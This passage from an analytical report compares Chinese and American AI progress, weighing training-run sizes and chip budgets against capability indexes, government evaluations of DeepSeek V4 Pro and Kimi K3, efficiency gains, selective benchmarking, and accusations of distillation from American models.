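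These shares are rough. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% if its Hailuo video models are excluded, and the cost of one of them, Hailuo 02, is very uncertain. Zhipu AI's reported spending covers only the computing it bought from other companies, so its true share may be lower. Denain and Wu also warn that research uses chips less efficiently than final runs do, so a share of spending is not a share of FLOP. This difference matters less here because spending roughly follows the time chips are in use.

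A developer behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, since it can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax fits this idea, but Zhipu AI doesn't. If Chinese developers generally did need fewer experiments, they could do larger final runs with the same chips. A developer that put MiniMax's share of its research budget into the final run, instead of OpenAI's share, could make that run more than twice as large.

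The two Chinese budgets also show that a country's chip supply can far exceed what one company can afford to use. At $2.25 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $250 million. That is more than either company spent on research compute in the entire year, although China had enough chips for dozens of such runs.

The same figures give an upper limit on the number of runs. Suppose half of each country's chips at the end of 2025 had gone to research, and every developer had divided its research computing as one of these three companies did. China could then have supported about 10 to 23 runs of 10^26 FLOP a year, and the United States about 80 to 200. The public record has three American runs of about that size or larger in total, and no confirmed Chinese one. Because the American limit is so far above the number of known American runs, a national shortage of chips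 alone can't explain the lack of a known Chinese run. The spare chips aren't evidence of a secret run either.

Chip supply is more useful for checking ratios. The largest known American run is probably about 25 times the size of Kimi K3's, a wider gap than the 7-to-1 or 10-to-1 ratio in chips. Either American developers devote a larger share of their chips to their biggest runs, or some large Chinese runs are missing from the record. The chip data don't show which explanation is right, but they make it unlikely that China has secretly matched the largest American runs.

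## Whether model performance shows China keeping pace

Chinese models are much closer to American ones in performance than in the size of their training runs. On broad sets of tests, the best Chinese models have recently been about four to eight months behind, while China's largest training runs are around two years behind in size. This difference has several possible explanations, each with different implications for using run counts.

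### Reading a delay from the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale even when they have taken different benchmarks. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is:

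expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's staff fit all these values together so that the predicted scores match the known scores as closely as possible. They fix the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

Suppose two models have capabilities of 150 and 158, and every benchmark has a slope of 0.2. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, they would score 50% and 83%. On an old benchmark with a difficulty of 125, they would score 99.3% and 99.9%, so the same gap in capability would barely show.

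Epoch AI measures China's delay by taking the best Chinese score on each day and calculating how long ago an American model first beat it, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the delay averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, and every model at the frontier was American. The 14-month delay was for GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

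The delay grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, so it depends on release dates as well as ability. In mid-December 2025, the best Chinese model, Qwen3-Max, had a score of 145.3. OpenAI's o3, released in April, had 146.8, so the delay was eight months. The score gap gives a similar estimate. The leader, Gemini 3 Pro, was 8.7 points ahead of Qwen3-Max, which is about seven and a half months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. But the 90% interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, nearly a year's worth of progress, so the delay estimated from any single model can be quite wrong.

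In a May 2026 update, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones rather than comparing countries. This is a reasonable substitute, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. This suggests a shorter delay than the earlier average, but part of the reason may be that the frontier was moving faster. Eight points in four months is 24 points a year, so Chinese models could be fewer months behind without having narrowed the gap in score.

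### How a 2.7% gap can be a delay of months

The top American and Chinese models score almost equally on Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points, or 2.7%, according to AI Index figures reported by Fortune (2026). The American lead was more than 300 points in May 2023. Stanford HAI concludes that the gap "has closed almost completely", although it notes growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks.

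The percentage means very little, because an Arena score has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the lead would fall to 1.6% without any change in the models. The difference in points is more useful. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds that users prefer the higher-rated model, so with a 39-point lead they would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

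The leading Arena score rose from just over 1,300 in May 2023 to roughly 1,500 in March 2026, or about 6 points a month. At that pace, gaining 39 points takes more than six months. This conversion is rough because progress was uneven, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's figure for the delay. When top scores on a benchmark rise slowly, even a small gap can take a long time to close.

### Government tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

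The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and described it as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's method resembles Epoch AI's, but every task has the same slope and each of five subject areas has equal weight. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which on CAISI's scale gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

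The lead is hard to see on some of the individual tests.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating programs, not public) | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% |

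The gaps are wider in the bottom three rows than in the top three, where China appears to have almost caught up. The bottom three include both tests that CAISI calls held-out, meaning that developers should not have been able to train on their questions. All three of these tests are also harder, so the wider gaps don't prove that DeepSeek trained on public test questions.

On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed near the level of GPT-5, then eight months old. CAISI serves a government with an interest in the result, but it chose its tests before seeing the scores and reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. An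 earlier CAISI evaluation had found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than American models and performed worse.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Kimi K3's results were the strongest evidence so far that China had caught up. According to Counterpoint Research (2026), it scored 57 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a model-testing company, just behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also came first on Arena's leaderboard for building web pages, 48 points ahead of Fable 5. Gordon reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027.

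Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and that none tested cybersecurity or long texts. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

Estimates of K3's delay vary several-fold depending on the index. By scaling01's calculations, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or about six months by the fitted trend lines. The Epoch comparison uses an unofficial score of 155.5, based on results from Epoch AI and Moonshot. The score's 90% interval covers more than four points, or almost four months of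 progress. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that the unofficial score lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so K3 may have been an ordinary step forward.

Governments tested K3 only on cybersecurity. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 reached 11, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes. In a separate test of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the best American models turned about 20 into attacks that could run any code, while K3 did not manage this for any of them. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. These gaps are large, but they are in a single field that Moonshot may not have emphasised in training.

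K3's delays on the two indexes measure how much earlier US models reached its level. The delay is longer when measured forward, as the time a Chinese model will take to match a recent US model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which scaling01 puts at about 161 on the index. On the current trend, a Chinese model would reach that level around March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, with a 90% range of roughly nine to 14 months.

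### Estimates in autumn 2026

K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Comparing models in the week of a Chinese release therefore tends to show an unusually small gap.

DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash the same month. Bloomberg Intelligence then put the performance gap at about 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper, but the estimate comes from an American company. Converting the percentage gap into months would require knowing how quickly the underlying scores were rising. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months. Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom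 Frequency's *America and China* in November.

| Date | Basis | Chinese delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average |
| January to May 2026 | the same index, open-weight against closed models | 4 months on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek's own tests of V4 Pro | 2 months |
| July 2026 | unofficial Epoch Capabilities Index score for K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
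| July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index for K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| October 2026 | Zhang's judgement | 2 to 3 months |
| November 2026 | Wang's judgement | 6 to 9 months |

Estimates of the delay from broader tests are mostly between four and eight months. The shorter estimates rely on the developer's choice of tests, an index weighted towards coding and agents, or one person's judgement. It seems sensible to give the broader tests more weight when judging general ability. The shorter estimates may be more relevant to a company that only wants a model to write software.

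### Similar scores from much smaller runs

The data behind Epoch AI's comparison include training compute for some models, so one can compare the size of a run directly with its result.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 FLOP | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 FLOP | 147.4 |
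| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8×10^24 FLOP | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 FLOP | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9×10^24 FLOP | 139.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | August 2025 | 3.6×10^24 FLOP | 138.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2×10^24 FLOP | 145.1 |

Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as "Speculative", and its figure for Grok 3 here is lower than the 4.6×10^26 on its 2025 list. On these estimates, Grok 4 used about 100 times as much compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking but scored only two points higher.

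Run size was a poor guide to the ranking of American models too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored slightly higher than Grok 3 with about a seventieth of the compute, probably in part because of reasoning training. Chinese developers are therefore not the only ones to get good results from small runs.

### More efficient training

In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the analyst Brendan Burke says that Chinese developers cut the compute needed for attention calculations tenfold because they were short of compute. This can't explain much by itself in pre-training, because attention accounted for only about 6% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so a tenfold saving would have reduced the total by about 5%. The saving matters more when models read or write very long texts, as they do in reinforcement learning and in use.

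Mixture-of-experts designs and better data probably save more compute, but American developers use them too. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 had similar scores and used similar amounts of compute. Qwen3-235B Thinking scored almost six points higher than gpt-oss-120b with the same compute, which is some evidence of a Chinese advantage, although the intervals for the two scores overlap.

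If efficiency is the main explanation, compute thresholds undervalue Chinese runs, because a Chinese run below 10^25 FLOP may produce a model as capable as one from a larger American run. But Chinese developers publish many of their methods, and an American company can combine them with more chips, so the advantage would last only until others copied it. Some Chinese industry leaders also seem concerned about a lack of compute. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Executives at the same conference named limited computing capacity as a main obstacle.

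### The advantage of following

Besides possibly needing fewer experiments, a developer that starts later benefits from general improvements in training. Google's Gemma 3 27B came out two years after GPT-4 and scored about five points higher with a ninth of the compute, which suggests that the compute needed for a given level falls at least threefold a year. (Google trained Gemma partly on the outputs of a larger model, so better methods may deserve only some of the credit.)

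If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer that waits seven months needs roughly half the compute to reach the same performance. But that leaves most of a tenfold or larger difference in run size unexplained. Following other developers may save more on research than on the final training run.

To the extent that this explanation is right, both kinds of evidence are accurate: the performance delay shows how soon China can reproduce an ability, while the size of its largest training runs is more relevant to whether it could develop one first. A follower also loses its advantage once it catches up, so a steady delay of several months won't necessarily shrink to zero.

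### Benchmarks that flatter

Developers can choose tests on which their models do well, and can train for the kinds of tasks in popular tests. The six-month difference between the two assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best evidence that this matters. K3's good coding results and weak FrontierMath results are also consistent with it.

American developers also choose which results to publish, so this practice overstates China's relative position only if Chinese models gain more from it. CAISI's comparison suggests that DeepSeek did, but one model isn't enough to show that Chinese models generally do. The good results are also at least partly real. Users voting on web pages preferred K3 to Fable 5. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company measures business use of AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle around 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the American cost. He still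 gave American models the advantage on the most complex tasks.

If benchmarks overstate how well Chinese models perform, the true gap is wider than the headline scores show, and closer to what run sizes would suggest. Held-out tests, which correct for some of this, still put DeepSeek V4 Pro only eight months behind. Overstated scores can therefore explain why some estimates are as low as one or two months, but probably not why the gap is so much shorter than two years.

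### Learning from American models

US agencies say distillation is central to Chinese progress. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of using distillation to extract abilities from American models since 2024. They called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the agencies' claims "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to technological self-reliance, according to Osmonbekov.

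Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs for training, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This adds strong evidence that the practice exists, but how much it improves the leading models is much less certain.

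The amounts of text are small compared with pre-training. The agencies describe billions of tokens, while Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. Training K2 on ten billion tokens of American output would take:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP

That is less than 0.1% of K2's pre-training compute. Distillation could therefore improve a model considerably while barely increasing its training compute, but it could not have replaced pre-training. The agencies also say that distillation let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it put at $5.6 million. Even if they are right about the cost of obtaining the ability, the V3 run used the same number of chip-hours, so its estimated FLOP would not change.

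The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak cybersecurity results. The public versions of American models refuse many hacking requests, which may have left K3 with fewer useful answers to learn from. But the results could also be weak because Moonshot concentrated on ordinary coding.

If distillation explains much of the similarity in performance, the benchmark scores of Chinese models partly reflect American training runs. The number and size of training runs would then be a better guide than benchmarks to what China could achieve without American models to learn from.

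American restrictions may soon provide a test of the agencies' account. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightens chip controls and cracks down on distillation. Because both are happening at once, a wider gap would not show which one caused it. A company with plenty of domestic chips would be a better test. If DeepSeek gets its planned Huawei cluster and its models still fall further behind after it loses access to the outputs of American models, that would support the agencies' account.
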